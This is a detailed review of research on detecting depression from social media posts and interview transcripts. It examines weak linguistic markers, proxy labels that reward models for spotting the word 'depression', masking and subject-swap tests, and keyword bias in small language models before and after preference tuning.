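Students with more symptoms of depression used "I" more often and wrote more negatively in sad stories, but neither marker was related to symptoms in happy stories. People often present the good parts of their lives on social media, so these markers may miss a depressed person who posts only about holidays and birthdays.

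Even in the sad stories, symptoms account for only about 2% of the variation in how often people use "I". Whether a story was sad or happy had a much larger effect. "I" made up 10.5% of the words in sad stories and 8.3% in happy ones, a difference nearly four times as large as the one associated with one standard deviation more symptoms. A program that counts "I" could therefore mistake a cheerful person's account of a funeral for a sign of depression.

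The contrast between sad and happy stories is less certain than the finding that the markers are weak. Tuck and colleagues tested four features of language, and the two contrasts they found were only just statistically significant (p = 0.036 and 0.037). However, the earlier experiment they set out to replicate, with 45 depressed adults, found a similar pattern for the word "I".

The use of "I" is related to other traits besides depression. *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences* (Witkowska, Beneda and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that links it to narcissism and to neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotions. In one of the studies cited, the link with depression shrank once researchers took neuroticism into account.

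They propose a different marker, how far a text describes someone as able to act. Their software scores this from −100 to 100 and uses context to distinguish "striving" from "struggling" to achieve a goal. A sentence about "sinking deeper and deeper" scored −47, and one about a new mother's first kilometre of running scored 56. In 17,664 tweets and 3,033 Reddit posts about the period after childbirth, posts about depressive experiences scored lower. The score could help detect the metaphors and events that word lists miss. But experts judged the posts without anyone assessing the writers, so the result doesn't show that the score can identify a depressed person.

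### Markers that fail for Black users

A language marker of depression can also work for one group of speakers and not for another. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores of 868 Black and White adults in the United States, matched by age and gender. White users with more severe depression used "I" more often, but there was no such relationship among Black users.

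Earlier datasets contained few posts by Black users, so Rai and colleagues trained models on such posts, using a similar amount of text from each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Training posts | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| **By White users** | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| **By Black users** | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black users' posts did not change the result for them. A second type of model, based on BERT, also did much worse for Black users. Adding more Black users to a dataset may therefore not be enough if the features stay the same.

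Black users also wrote "I" more often overall. A program that used the same cutoff for "I" use for everyone would therefore flag more of them, without being any better at finding those who were depressed.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects to the first explanation because Facebook is public, and people who face racism as well as the stigma of mental illness may talk about their depression only in private. De Freitas adds that short posts give little context and that newer models might interpret them better.

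These objections are plausible, but the reply contains no new data. It also doesn't help anyone who wants to screen public posts, because private disclosures don't appear in them. Munmun De Choudhury, who studies mental health on social media, told Science News, in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, that there are "profound public health implications" if such programs miss depression in a large part of the population.

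### When the text does not contain the answer

Most short texts cover only a few symptoms. Xinkai Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, had three recent language models mark each PHQ-9 symptom in Reddit posts as present, absent or unclear. In posts from a group of mental health forums that included r/depression, the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, found an average of 2.3 of the nine symptoms per post. They found an average of fewer than 0.5 in posts from forums on subjects such as anxiety, relationships and homelessness, none of them specifically about depression. The models marked a symptom as absent in at most about 0.5% of their judgements, so they marked almost all the remaining symptoms as unclear.

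Developers must decide how to treat those unclear symptoms. The prompt in *EDA* (2026), a system that analyses interviews, includes the warning "Absence of mention is not denial." In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026), 11 open models rated 189 interviews. Instructing them to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the median share of people flagged by 27 percentage points.

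Asking people about their symptoms produces more informative text. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a language model scored interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia. It scored self-reported symptoms more accurately from structured interviews than from open conversations, where it underestimated depression and guilt.

People who seek help often describe their symptoms without being asked. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, trained a model on conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer. The model's estimates from a person's first week of messages correlated at 0.67 with PHQ-9 scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 in earlier research on Facebook posts and text messages. The comparison is loose because the populations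 differ, and about 80% of the Ash users scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. But these users wrote at length about their mood and sleep, which people seldom do in ordinary posts.

Even a large amount of text isn't enough to detect depression if it's about other things. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents, about 30,000 messages each. The models had to predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires on social and online experiences, not depression scores. They often treated supportive messages as evidence that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent had reported otherwise. A model could make a similar mistake with depression, since a lively exchange of jokes reveals little about how someone feels afterwards.

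The labels for implicit cases are uncertain too. Xinkai Chen reports that a mental health professional rechecked PRIMATE, a set of Reddit posts labelled for PHQ-9 symptoms, and found many posts wrongly labelled as showing loss of pleasure. Agreement between readers doesn't show that their labels are right. In the study by Ganesan and colleagues, the two experts' total scores correlated at 0.83 with each other but only 0.68 with the participants' own reports.

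Questionnaires avoid the problem of interpretation, but they have errors too. Tieleman and colleagues had another language model check the Ash conversations, and it found direct evidence against the person's PHQ-9 score in 10% of them, and in 33% among people with minimal scores. If someone hides their distress on the questionnaire but a detector picks it up from the conversation, the correct detection counts as a false positive.

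## How training labels teach a model to look for the word

Few developers have questionnaire scores or clinical assessments for thousands of social media users, so many use a proxy label, one based on something easier to collect, often the word "depression" itself. A model can then score well by finding people who talk about depression, and the test won't reveal this because its labels come from the same source.

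### Labels that need no assessment

Three proxy labels are common. The last column of the table gives examples of people who would get the label by mistake.

| Proxy label | Who counts as depressed | Possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated diagnosis** | Anyone who posts "I was diagnosed with depression" or similar | Someone who recovered years ago |
| **Forum membership** | Anyone who starts a thread in a depression forum | A mother asking how to help her son |
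| **Keyword match** | Anyone who uses a word beginning with "depress" | Someone complaining about the weather |

All three also miss depressed people who never mention the subject, and those are the people a screening program would be most useful for.

Some developers go further and extend a person's label to everything that person writes. *DECK*, a 2022 paper by Novikova and Shkaruta, uses a Twitter dataset of this kind. If a user posts a diagnosis, the user's other tweets are also labeled as depressed. Most of what a depressed person posts isn't about depression, so many of the "depressed" examples are probably tweets about things like lunch or football.

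### How a one-word rule could score 100%

Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017) noticed this problem and took steps against it when they built the Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis (RSDD) dataset, introduced in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*. They searched Reddit for statements of a depression diagnosis, and three people read each match. The search also found hypotheticals, denials and quotations, including one in which a user quoted their brother announcing his own diagnosis. They kept a user only if at least two of the three readers accepted the claim, which left 9,210 diagnosed users.

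They also needed controls, users who were presumably not depressed. To keep depressed people out of this group, they chose 107,274 users who had never posted in a mental health forum or used a term related to depression or mental health.

Every diagnosed user had therefore written about depression at least once, in the post that stated the diagnosis, and no control user had. A program that flagged anyone who had used a depression term would have classified all 116,484 users correctly. It would also have flagged anyone outside the dataset who had once mentioned a depressed sister. Yates and colleagues kept models from learning this rule by deleting every post by a diagnosed user that contained a depression term or came from a mental health forum.

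Novikova and Shkaruta did not take this precaution in one of their experiments. They used 273 tweets about depression from PHM2017, with 273 tweets about its other five illnesses as controls. Karisani and Agichtein had collected the tweets by searching for each illness by name, so the word "depression" alone separates the two groups almost perfectly. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, scored an F1 of 100% on the 57 test tweets, and BERT made only two mistakes.

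The same RoBERTa model scored 45% on the tweets labelled by stated diagnosis. About half of those tweets count as depressed, so flagging all of them would have scored about 67%.

The choice of controls can make the task easy even for a classifier that doesn't rely on a single word, because it can separate the posts by topic with little need to recognise depression. In the word-deletion experiment described earlier, Tang, Guo and colleagues took their depressed examples from a forum for anxiety and depression. A simple word-count classifier was 99% accurate when the controls were posts from cooking and healthy-eating forums, and 93% accurate when they were personal stories, for instance about relationships.

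### How many datasets use proxy labels

*AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis presented at the AAAI conference, states that about 75% of datasets rely on "weak supervision". The paper's category includes forum membership, self-disclosure keywords and labels by crowdworkers.

The figure is poorly supported. The titles of the two papers cited for it refer to diagnosing depression from several kinds of data, such as facial data, and mention neither social media nor labelling. The category is also too broad to show how often labels depend on keywords, because a crowdworker who reads a post and judges its meaning may avoid the mistake that a keyword match makes.

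The meta-analysis also reports its own count, from 67 studies published between 2022 and 2025.

| Source of the label | Share |
|---|---|
| **Human annotation** | 76.5% |
| **Self-report questionnaire** | 10.3% |
| **Clinical assessment or records** | 7.4% |
| **Stated diagnosis or other self-disclosure** | 5.9% |

About 82% of the labels came from neither a questionnaire nor a clinician, but only 5.9% came from self-disclosure. This count doesn't separate the types cleanly, because "human annotation" includes semi-automated tags and tags that Reddit users attach to their posts. The survey by Bucur and colleagues is clearer. It found that about a third of new datasets were labelled by stated diagnosis. Both counts support the claim that clinical labels are rare, but not that three quarters of datasets take their labels from keywords or forums.

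### One use of the word in a year

To measure how misleading a keyword label is, researchers need a better label for the same people. In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) collected up to a year of Twitter activity from 1,006 people whose scores on the Zung depression scale, a symptom questionnaire, provide such a label.

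Kelley and colleagues labelled a participant as depressed if a word beginning with "depress" appeared in their tweets even once. Such words appeared on only 2% of the days on which participants tweeted, but the rule labelled 44% of participants as depressed.

Such a rare word can label so many people because each person has many chances to use it. If it appeared at random on 2% of everyone's tweeting days, the chance of at least one use in n days would be

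1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18% for 10 days, 45% for 30 days and 87% for 100 days. In reality, some people use the word far more than others, so these percentages are only a guide. They do show that the label partly measures how often someone tweets.

Kelley and colleagues then trained one model to predict the keyword label and another to predict whether a person scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for depression. Both models took as input the share of words in categories such as pronouns and negative emotions.

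| | Keyword label | Questionnaire label |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 83.6% | 57% |
| **AUROC** | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| **Recall** | 76.9% | 52% |
| **Share of non-depressed people correctly cleared** | 88.9% | 63% |

A paper that reported only the first column would seem to describe a good depression detector. The second column is close to guessing.

Kelley and colleagues had removed every day on which the keyword appeared, so the keyword model must have used other features of how these people write to do this well. They conclude that people who discuss depression have a distinct style. Some of the effect may come from how much people write, since the software also counts words, and people who write more have more chances to use any particular word.

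Only half of the people with the keyword label scored above the questionnaire's cutoff. The paper doesn't include the share for all participants, but its accuracy figures imply roughly 45%. The probability of depression was therefore about 50% for people who used the word at least once in a year, compared with about 45% for all participants, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The ratio was 3.3 in the tweets from Shao and colleagues, but that figure compares a keyword in a single tweet with the label for the same tweet.

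The questionnaire result may somewhat understate how well tweets can predict depression. Participants answered the questions once, while the tweets covered the year before, and word categories are a crude summary of what people write. In a separate analysis, the text explained only 2.5% of the variation in depression scores, and the same model predicted anxiety slightly better. A stronger language model might predict depression better from the same tweets. But both models in the table had the same limitations, so these can't explain the gap between them.

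### Models that fail on the next dataset

A model that has learned the peculiarities of one dataset should do worse on another. In *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022), Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Keith Harrigian and colleagues that depression models often generalise poorly. Zhang and colleagues point out that even three datasets all drawn from Reddit differ in which forums they include, how much time they cover and how their creators identified depressed users.

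*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) tested transfer between three Reddit datasets. An unrestricted BERT model often did worse on a new dataset than models limited to questionnaire symptoms, and even simple pattern matching beat it in many cases. The paper's explanation is that an unrestricted BERT can learn shortcuts created by how each dataset was built.

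There is little evidence on how well models transfer between platforms. Tang, Jin and colleagues found only five studies that trained a model on one platform and tested it on another. They report an average drop of 4.5% in F1, but one of the three papers they cite for this figure is about classifying biological cells, so the average is hard to trust.

Poor transfer doesn't prove that keywords are the cause. A model could also transfer poorly because tweets are shorter than Reddit posts, people discuss different subjects on the two sites, or slang changes.

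### A diagnosis from 2014 in a dataset from 2021

A stated diagnosis can also go out of date. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) collected newer tweets from the accounts in a widely used 2015 Twitter dataset. An annotator then looked for signs of depression in samples of users from three periods, reading up to 30 tweets per user. These were the tweets that had most increased a classifier's estimate that the user was depressed.

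| Period | Users in the depression group with visible evidence of depression | AUROC of a classifier trained and tested on that period |
|---|---|---|
| **2012–2015** | 164 of 215 (76%) | 0.71 |
| **2015–2018** | 49 of 107 (46%) | 0.66 |
| **2018–2021** | 31 of 79 (39%) | 0.68 |

The share of users with visible evidence fell by almost half, but the classifier did only slightly worse. If it had relied mainly on signs of depression, its performance should have dropped much more.

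Harrigian and Dredze suggest that the classifier was partly detecting the kind of person who discloses a diagnosis on Twitter. Users in the depression group often wrote about sex, drugs and family conflict, which most people avoid in public. Someone willing to tweet about those subjects is probably also more willing to tweet about a diagnosis, and may still be that open after the depression has passed. They write that detection becomes "essentially, a topic-classification task".

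The depression group also contained an unusual number of fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the control group an unusual number of daily horoscopes. Harrigian and Dredze attribute the fan accounts to discussions of young celebrities' mental health around the time the data was collected. They filtered out such tweets before measuring the classifier's performance, but a developer who hadn't noticed them would have trained a model that treats horoscopes as evidence against depression.

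The evidence figures depend on one annotator's judgement, and agreement with two others was only fair to moderate. Thirty tweets may also miss signs of depression elsewhere in an account. The control labels contain errors too. In the first period, 3 of the 83 controls checked showed strong evidence of depression, and 15 showed at least some.

### Removing the posts about depression

Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) extended the approach of RSDD to nine conditions in *SMHD* (Self-reported Mental Health Diagnoses). They collected posts from 20,406 Reddit users who reported a diagnosis and 335,952 controls who had posted in similar forums. They removed every post that came from a mental health forum or contained a mental health term, such as the name of a condition, though they don't guarantee that their list of terms and forums is complete.

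They also found that diagnosed users were more likely than controls to use words such as "depressed" in almost any forum, even one about politics. The word carries some information about the writer, so removing it discards that information along with the shortcut.

Removing the diagnosed users' posts about mental health also leaves almost no mentions of depression in the training data, because the controls in RSDD and SMHD are people who never mentioned mental health. The average RSDD user wrote 969 posts, yet no control ever wrote about a brother's depression or shared an article on the subject. A model trained on this data gains nothing by looking for the word, but it also can't learn how to treat a healthy person's post that says "my sister is depressed", because the data contains no such examples.

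### What a classifier loses without the depression forums

In *Detecting Linguistic Traces of Depression in Topic-Restricted Text*, Wolohan, Hiraga and colleagues (2018) measured how much a classifier depends on posts about depression. They labelled 4,947 Reddit users as depressed because those users had started a thread in r/depression. The 7,159 controls had started one in r/AskReddit, a general question forum. Two of the researchers read 150 posts from r/depression and agreed that 147 indicated at least a self-diagnosis of depression-like symptoms, so posting there was a fairly good guide to whether these users believed they had such symptoms.

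Wolohan and colleagues trained a support vector machine on all the users' posts, then repeated the experiment without posts from 17 forums related to depression. They also tested the first classifier on the remaining posts without retraining it.

| Training posts | Test posts | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | All | 81.8% | 0.786 | 0.729 |
| **All** | Without depression forums | 78.0% | 0.732 | 0.648 |
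| **Without depression forums** | Without depression forums | 78.7% | 0.752 | 0.681 |

The second row is closest to training a classifier on people who discuss their depression and then using it on people who don't. AUROC falls by 0.054. Retraining recovers 0.020 of that, which suggests that the first classifier underused some useful signs because the posts about depression were easier to learn from.

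The accuracy figures understate the loss. Wolohan and colleagues excluded anyone with too little text, and removing the depression forums pushed 623 depressed users but only six controls below the limit. Calling everyone a control would therefore have been right 59% of the time with the forum posts included and 62% without them. The classifier's advantage over that rule shrinks from about 23 percentage points to 16.

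The restricted posts probably still contain many depression keywords, because Wolohan and colleagues only removed certain forums. A post in a gaming forum that mentioned being depressed stayed in the data. These users had also been willing to post in r/depression. People who hide their depression from everyone may write differently, so the loss for that group could be larger.

### Deleting words and sentences from video transcripts

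A more direct approach is masking: deleting or hiding chosen words or sentences to see how far a model's result depends on them. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (August 2026) used it to test *DepressionAgent*, a system that assesses YouTube video blogs. In some roles, the system's language model describes what the person says and how they sound and look. In others, it argues for and against depression before reaching a verdict. Zhu and colleagues didn't train it on depression labels, so the test measures how much a prompted model uses explicit language, not a habit learned from this dataset.

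They first deleted depression-related words from the transcripts, then deleted every sentence that contained one.

| Transcript | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 92.43% | 92.73% | 93.67% | 93.20% |
| **Words deleted** | 90.17% | 92.96% | 88.98% | 90.93% |
| **Sentences deleted** | 86.89% | 92.89% | 82.65% | 87.47% |

Without the explicit language, the share of depressed speakers that the system misses rises from about 6% to 11% and then 17%. Precision hardly changes, so the flags it does raise are about as reliable as before.

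The system could still use the audio and video, which Zhu and colleagues left unchanged. Without the transcript, these gave an F1 of only 54.80% in a separate test, so most of the remaining performance probably comes from other things the speakers say. However, the deleted words were still audible in the recordings, and the model may have used them. The prompts tell it to describe features of the voice such as pitch and pauses, which should limit this, but the experiment can't rule it out.

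### What masking leaves open

After masking, a model can still use related words. "Therapist", "Prozac" and "antidepressants" were among the words most typical of depressed users in the data from Wolohan and colleagues. If "depressed" is masked but "Prozac" is not, the model may still be finding people who talk about treatment, whether their own or someone else's.

Deleting whole sentences removes more of these clues, but it can also remove real evidence. For example, deleting the invented sentence "I've been so depressed I haven't washed in a week" removes the keyword, the self-reference and a description of a serious symptom. If the model's prediction then changes, any of the three losses could be the cause. The drop from 93.20% to 87.47% therefore doesn't measure keyword dependence alone.

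A small drop in score after masking the keyword doesn't prove that a model handles it correctly, either. Suppose a model flags every text that contains "depressed" and also recognises most depressed writers from other signs. Deleting the word from their posts would barely lower its score, but the model would still flag anyone who describes a sister as depressed. Masking mainly tests whether a model can detect depression without the word. To test whether the word misleads the model, researchers have to keep it in the text and change whom it describes.

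### Changing only the subject

In a subject-swap test, each text is paired with another that differs only in who is depressed. The sentences in this table are invented, and the last two columns show how two simple rules would classify them.

| Sentence | Describes the speaker's depression? | Rule: contains "depressed" | Rule: contains "depressed" and "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am depressed." | Yes | Flag | Flag |
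| "My sister is depressed." | No | Flag | No flag |
| "I think my sister is depressed." | No | Flag | Flag |

The first two sentences expose a model that reacts only to the keyword, because it gives both the same answer. A model could still get both right by checking for the word "I", so the third sentence tests for that shortcut. A model must identify whom "depressed" describes to get all three right.

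The result is also easier to interpret than a masking score. Suppose a model flags 180 of 200 first-person texts and still flags 150 of those 180 after the swap. The swap changes only the subject, so the model flags those 150 texts regardless of whose depression they describe.

The closest published tests appear to be in *DECK*, which contains 23 tests for depression classifiers. In three of them, Novikova and Shkaruta replaced "I", "me" and "my" with third-person pronouns, but only in texts labelled non-depressed. In a fourth, they made the opposite change in texts labelled depressed. The correct answer stayed the same in all four. None of the 23 tests changes "I" to "she" in a text labelled depressed, with a changed verdict as the correct answer.

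A model that ignored pronouns completely would therefore do as well on these four tests as on the original texts. The models' average scores on the tests were not significantly different from their ordinary accuracy. Novikova and Shkaruta interpret this as a sign that the models rely on first-person pronouns, but it fits the explanation that the models ignore them at least as well.

Some evidence suggests that current systems would fail a proper subject swap at least sometimes. Five psychiatrists reviewed DepressionAgent's reasoning on 30 videos and found that a recurring error was treating a description of someone else's depression as the speaker's own. In one example, the speaker made an educational statement about suicide risk, and the system recorded it as personal experience. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and it can't be seen in the masking scores.

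A subject swap needs careful labels. "My sister is depressed" should be labelled negative for a program that judges single posts, but it is not evidence that the author is well. A program that judges authors should base its verdict on the author's other posts, so a test that treats "not depressed" as the correct answer could mark an accurate verdict as an error.

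## How large language models respond to the word and to its absence

The small open models that Shao and colleagues prompted relied on the depression keyword, even though the prompt included an example of a third-party mention. Further training reduced one model's false alarms, but that model then missed more of the depressed tweets that lacked the keyword. No published test seems to show whether the strongest current models behave the same way.

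### Five small models, eleven questions

The models have roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt contains eleven questions, one on self-reference, nine on symptoms and one on depression. The table shows scores for the models' answers on the 3,132 DepTweet tweets.

| Model | Replies in the required format | Depression F1 | Self-reference F1 | All eleven answers right |
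|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 94.8% | 83.6 | 84.1 | 39.5% |
| **Mistral Nemo** | 65.7% | 87.2 | 82.7 | 25.2% |
| **Phi 3.5 mini** | 77.4% | 78.4 | 85.1 | 17.8% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 96.0% | 86.5 | 81.2 | 35.3% |
| **Yi 1.5 9B** | 97.9% | 84.1 | 85.3 | 30.6% |

These are micro F1 scores, which for a single yes-or-no question equal the percentage of correct answers. Flagging every tweet that contains a keyword would score about 75 or 76, so the models gained between 3 and 12 points by reading the whole tweet.

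Mistral's lead is uncertain because its F1 of 87.2 must exclude some badly formatted replies. If all of them counted as errors, its F1 could not exceed 65.7. The badly formatted replies aren't a random sample, because Mistral gave short, incomplete replies more often when a tweet had nothing to do with depression.

All five models scored lower on self-reference than a program that always answered "yes" would, because about 87% of the tweets describe the speaker's own state. The problem is even clearer for loss of interest. Fewer than 2% of the tweets express it, so always answering "no" would score 98.2. The models scored between 50.0 and 90.2, which means they often reported the symptom where the annotators did not find it. They did much better than a constant answer on low mood, scoring 77.2 to 82.0 against 51.2.

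Some of the self-reference errors may come from an inconsistent definition. Shao and colleagues define self-reference in one place as the speaker describing their own mental state, and in another as the speaker describing their own depression. An invented tweet such as "So happy with the new flat" meets the first definition but not the second. The annotators must have used the broader definition, because they answered "yes" for 73% of the non-depressed tweets. A model that used the narrower definition would get most of those tweets wrong.

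Few replies were fully correct, mainly because each had to answer eleven questions. Multiplying Llama's eleven scores gives 34%, the share expected if its errors were independent, while the actual share was 39.5%. Llama got all nine symptoms right in 54.3% of tweets, the symptoms and the depression verdict right in 51.3%, and all of these plus self-reference right in 39.5%. So in nearly a quarter of the tweets where Llama judged the symptoms and depression correctly, it was wrong about whether the speaker was describing their own state.

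### More false alarms with the word, more misses without it

All five models had a higher false positive rate on tweets with a depression keyword and a higher false negative rate on tweets without one. Shao and colleagues found no such pattern for self-reference.

Three older models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mental health, MentaLLaMA, MentalBART and MentalT5, showed the same skew. They flagged most of the non-depressed tweets as depressed. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite pattern, with these models producing fewer false positives when a keyword is present. This is probably a mistake, because the accompanying figure's caption, the later error rates for Llama and the paper's conclusion all contradict it.

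Some skew of this kind is reasonable. In this sample, 77% of the tweets with a keyword are labelled depressed, compared with 26% of those without. If the rest of a tweet is ambiguous, a careful human reader should also lean towards "yes" when the keyword is there and "no" when it isn't, and that reader's mistakes would follow the same pattern. The keyword does harm when it outweighs clearer evidence, for instance in a tweet that is plainly about a sister. The published error rates don't show how many of the models' mistakes happened this way.

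### Training Llama on the models' own replies

Shao and colleagues then tried to improve Llama with the replies they had already collected. They counted a reply as correct only if all eleven answers matched the human labels. All five models gave a correct reply for 87 tweets, only some did for 1,963, and none did for the remaining 1,082. They took the training data from the 1,963 tweets and tested Llama on the 1,082.

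The researchers compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program shows Llama a tweet with a correct reply and adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of that reply more probable. The middle group provided about 4,200 correct replies.

Direct preference optimization also uses the wrong replies. Each training example pairs a correct and a wrong reply to the same tweet, and the program adjusts the parameters to reduce

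loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(correct) / p₀(correct)) − log(p(wrong) / p₀(wrong))]).

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The loss falls when the correct reply becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. If two replies differ mainly in whether they attribute the depression to the speaker or to a sister, preference optimization concentrates on that difference. Imitation treats every word of the correct reply alike, and a typical reply had more than 700 words and word fragments.

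Each method was run on two versions of the training data. The first accepted only replies whose first answers were all correct. The second used a model's last answer to each question, in case it had revised its first. Few models revised anything, so the versions are almost identical, except that two other replies in the second replace six from the first.

The table shows the results on the hardest tweets. The false positive rate is the share of non-depressed tweets that Llama flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of depressed tweets that it missed.

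| Version of Llama | False positives, keyword | False negatives, keyword | False positives, no keyword | False negatives, no keyword | All eleven right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 56% | 10% | 32% | 33% | 0.0% |
| **Fine-tuned, first answers** | 47% | 5% | 13% | 39% | 12.0% |
| **Fine-tuned, last answers** | 54% | 5% | 22% | 34% | 12.8% |
| **Preference-tuned, first answers** | 42% | 8% | 6% | 51% | 22.0% |
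| **Preference-tuned, last answers** | 41% | 8% | 6% | 52% | 23.7% |

Preference optimization cut false positives from 56% to about 41% on tweets with a keyword, and from 32% to 6% on tweets without one. However, among tweets without a keyword, the share of depressed tweets that Llama missed rose from a third to half.

At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 tweets without a keyword indicated depression, the original Llama would flag 355 tweets, 67 of them correctly. The preference-tuned version would flag 102, 48 of them correctly. Precision would rise from 19% to 47%, but the tuned version would miss 19 more of the 100. It might suit a service whose staff have to read every flagged tweet, but it would be a poor choice for finding people who never use the word.

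Tuning also made Llama's verdicts depend more on the keyword. The original Llama flagged 56% of the non-depressed tweets with a keyword and 32% of those without, a gap of 24 points. In the last preference-tuned version, the gap was 35 points (41% against 6%). Among depressed tweets, the gap grew from 23 points (90% against 67%) to 44 (92% against 48%). By this measure, tuning increased the bias, although Shao and colleagues present it as a way to reduce both bias and errors. It did reduce errors in three of these four groups of tweets, all but the depressed tweets without a keyword.

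The way they selected the training replies may be the reason. A model that relies on the keyword is most likely to be right about a tweet when the keyword and the label agree. Such tweets would then supply most of the correct replies, and tweets labeled depressed but without a keyword would supply few, so Llama would learn from examples in which the keyword and the label usually agreed.

### Why the hardest tweets flatter the tuned models

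The original Llama scores 0% for fully correct replies because Shao and colleagues chose tweets on which it had already failed. Almost any other version would score higher on those tweets, even if it were no better overall, so the rise from 0% to 23.7% exaggerates the benefit of tuning. A fairer test would have set tweets aside before running any of the models.

The selection affects the depression verdicts less, because a single wrong symptom was enough to put a tweet in the hard group. The original Llama's depression F1 was 75.0 on these tweets, compared with 83.6 on the full set. The selection could still explain some of the fall in false positives, but not the rise in false negatives, because choosing tweets that the original model got wrong should make every later version look better.

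The two nearly identical training sets also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. With supervised fine-tuning, the false positive rate on tweets without a keyword was 13% in one run and 22% in the other, and the depression F1 scores were 79.4 and 75.8. Eight different replies among thousands are unlikely to explain gaps of that size. Preference optimization was steadier, with error rates that differed by at most one point between runs, so the trade-off it produced is probably real. The suggestion that revised answers improve training is much weaker, since it rests on a rise from 22.0% to 23.7%.

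Only Llama was tuned, and the paper gives the tuned versions' scores only for the hardest tweets. The rate of missed tweets might be lower in an ordinary collection, where more of the implicit cases are easy to recognise.

### When the model matters more than the patient

Error rates measured on one model may not apply to another, even one of similar size. In October 2026, Lin showed how large these differences can be with 880 "raters" built from 11 open models of up to 21 billion parameters. Each rater combined a model with an instruction, an answer format and a scoring method. Three of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini, were also in the tweet experiment.

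All 880 raters scored the same 189 interviews, whose participants had filled in the PHQ-8. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in the summed symptom scores, compared with 10.5% for stable differences between the participants.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in how readily the models give high scores. In their typical set-ups, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked participants about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But among 100 people, 30 of whom have a PHQ-8 score of at least 10, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Even among raters with an AUROC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed, on average, on about 40% of the participants.

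Trivial changes to the prompt also affected the results. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged shifted by a median of 21 points. That is almost as large as the original Llama's 24-point gap between non-depressed tweets with and without a keyword.

Lin did not test depression keywords, but the results affect how researchers should measure the keywords' influence. A high false positive rate on keyword tweets could simply mean that a model flags nearly everything, as MentaLLaMA did. Comparing tweets with and without the word, using the same model and prompt, is more informative. Adjusting the cutoff would not remove a difference between the two groups. In the interviews, resetting the cutoffs with questionnaire scores from 40 participants raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement between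 raters, but the raters still disagreed about one participant in five.

The interviews' licences required local processing, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT or Claude. The raters also had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Lin notes that the most capable models available may behave differently when people use them as intended.

### What newer models have been tested on

As of December 2026, no study seems to have reported a frontier model's errors separately for third-party mentions, general mentions and implicit expression of depression. Such a test would be needed to settle whether the pattern persists in these models. The error rates from the tweet experiment come from small models released in 2024 and should not be applied to current frontier models. Several recent studies cover parts of the question, but most use older or smaller models and some concern conditions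 other than depression.

The closest evidence on third-party and general mentions comes from Weibo. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3 to find posts with explicit evidence of any of seven mental disorders, including depression. Such evidence included a diagnosis, treatment or self-disclosure. Three researchers then checked 100 flagged posts and 100 unflagged ones. Twelve of the flagged posts were errors, mostly posts by caregivers or general information. Eighteen of the unflagged posts should have been flagged, and these more often contained implicit self-reference, weak mentions of medication or reports by relatives.

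These two kinds of error are much the same as those in the tweets, but the audit provides little evidence about depression because it contained fewer than 30 posts per condition and the caregiver errors were especially common for autism. The reported recall of 83% also depends on checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts. If the model flagged 200 of every 1,000 posts and made errors at the same rates, it would find 176 of the relevant posts and miss 144, a recall of 55%.

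Models also had trouble with indirect wording in Arabic. *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (Alqahtani, Salama and Diab, 2026) tested how well two models found personal disclosures in communities for borderline personality disorder, bipolar disorder and ADHD. On 192 posts with agreed human labels, GPT-4.1 found 85% of the disclosures and the open model Qwen3-235B found 61%. GPT-4.1 agreed least with the annotators on posts from the bipolar community, where people disclosed their condition more indirectly and metaphorically.

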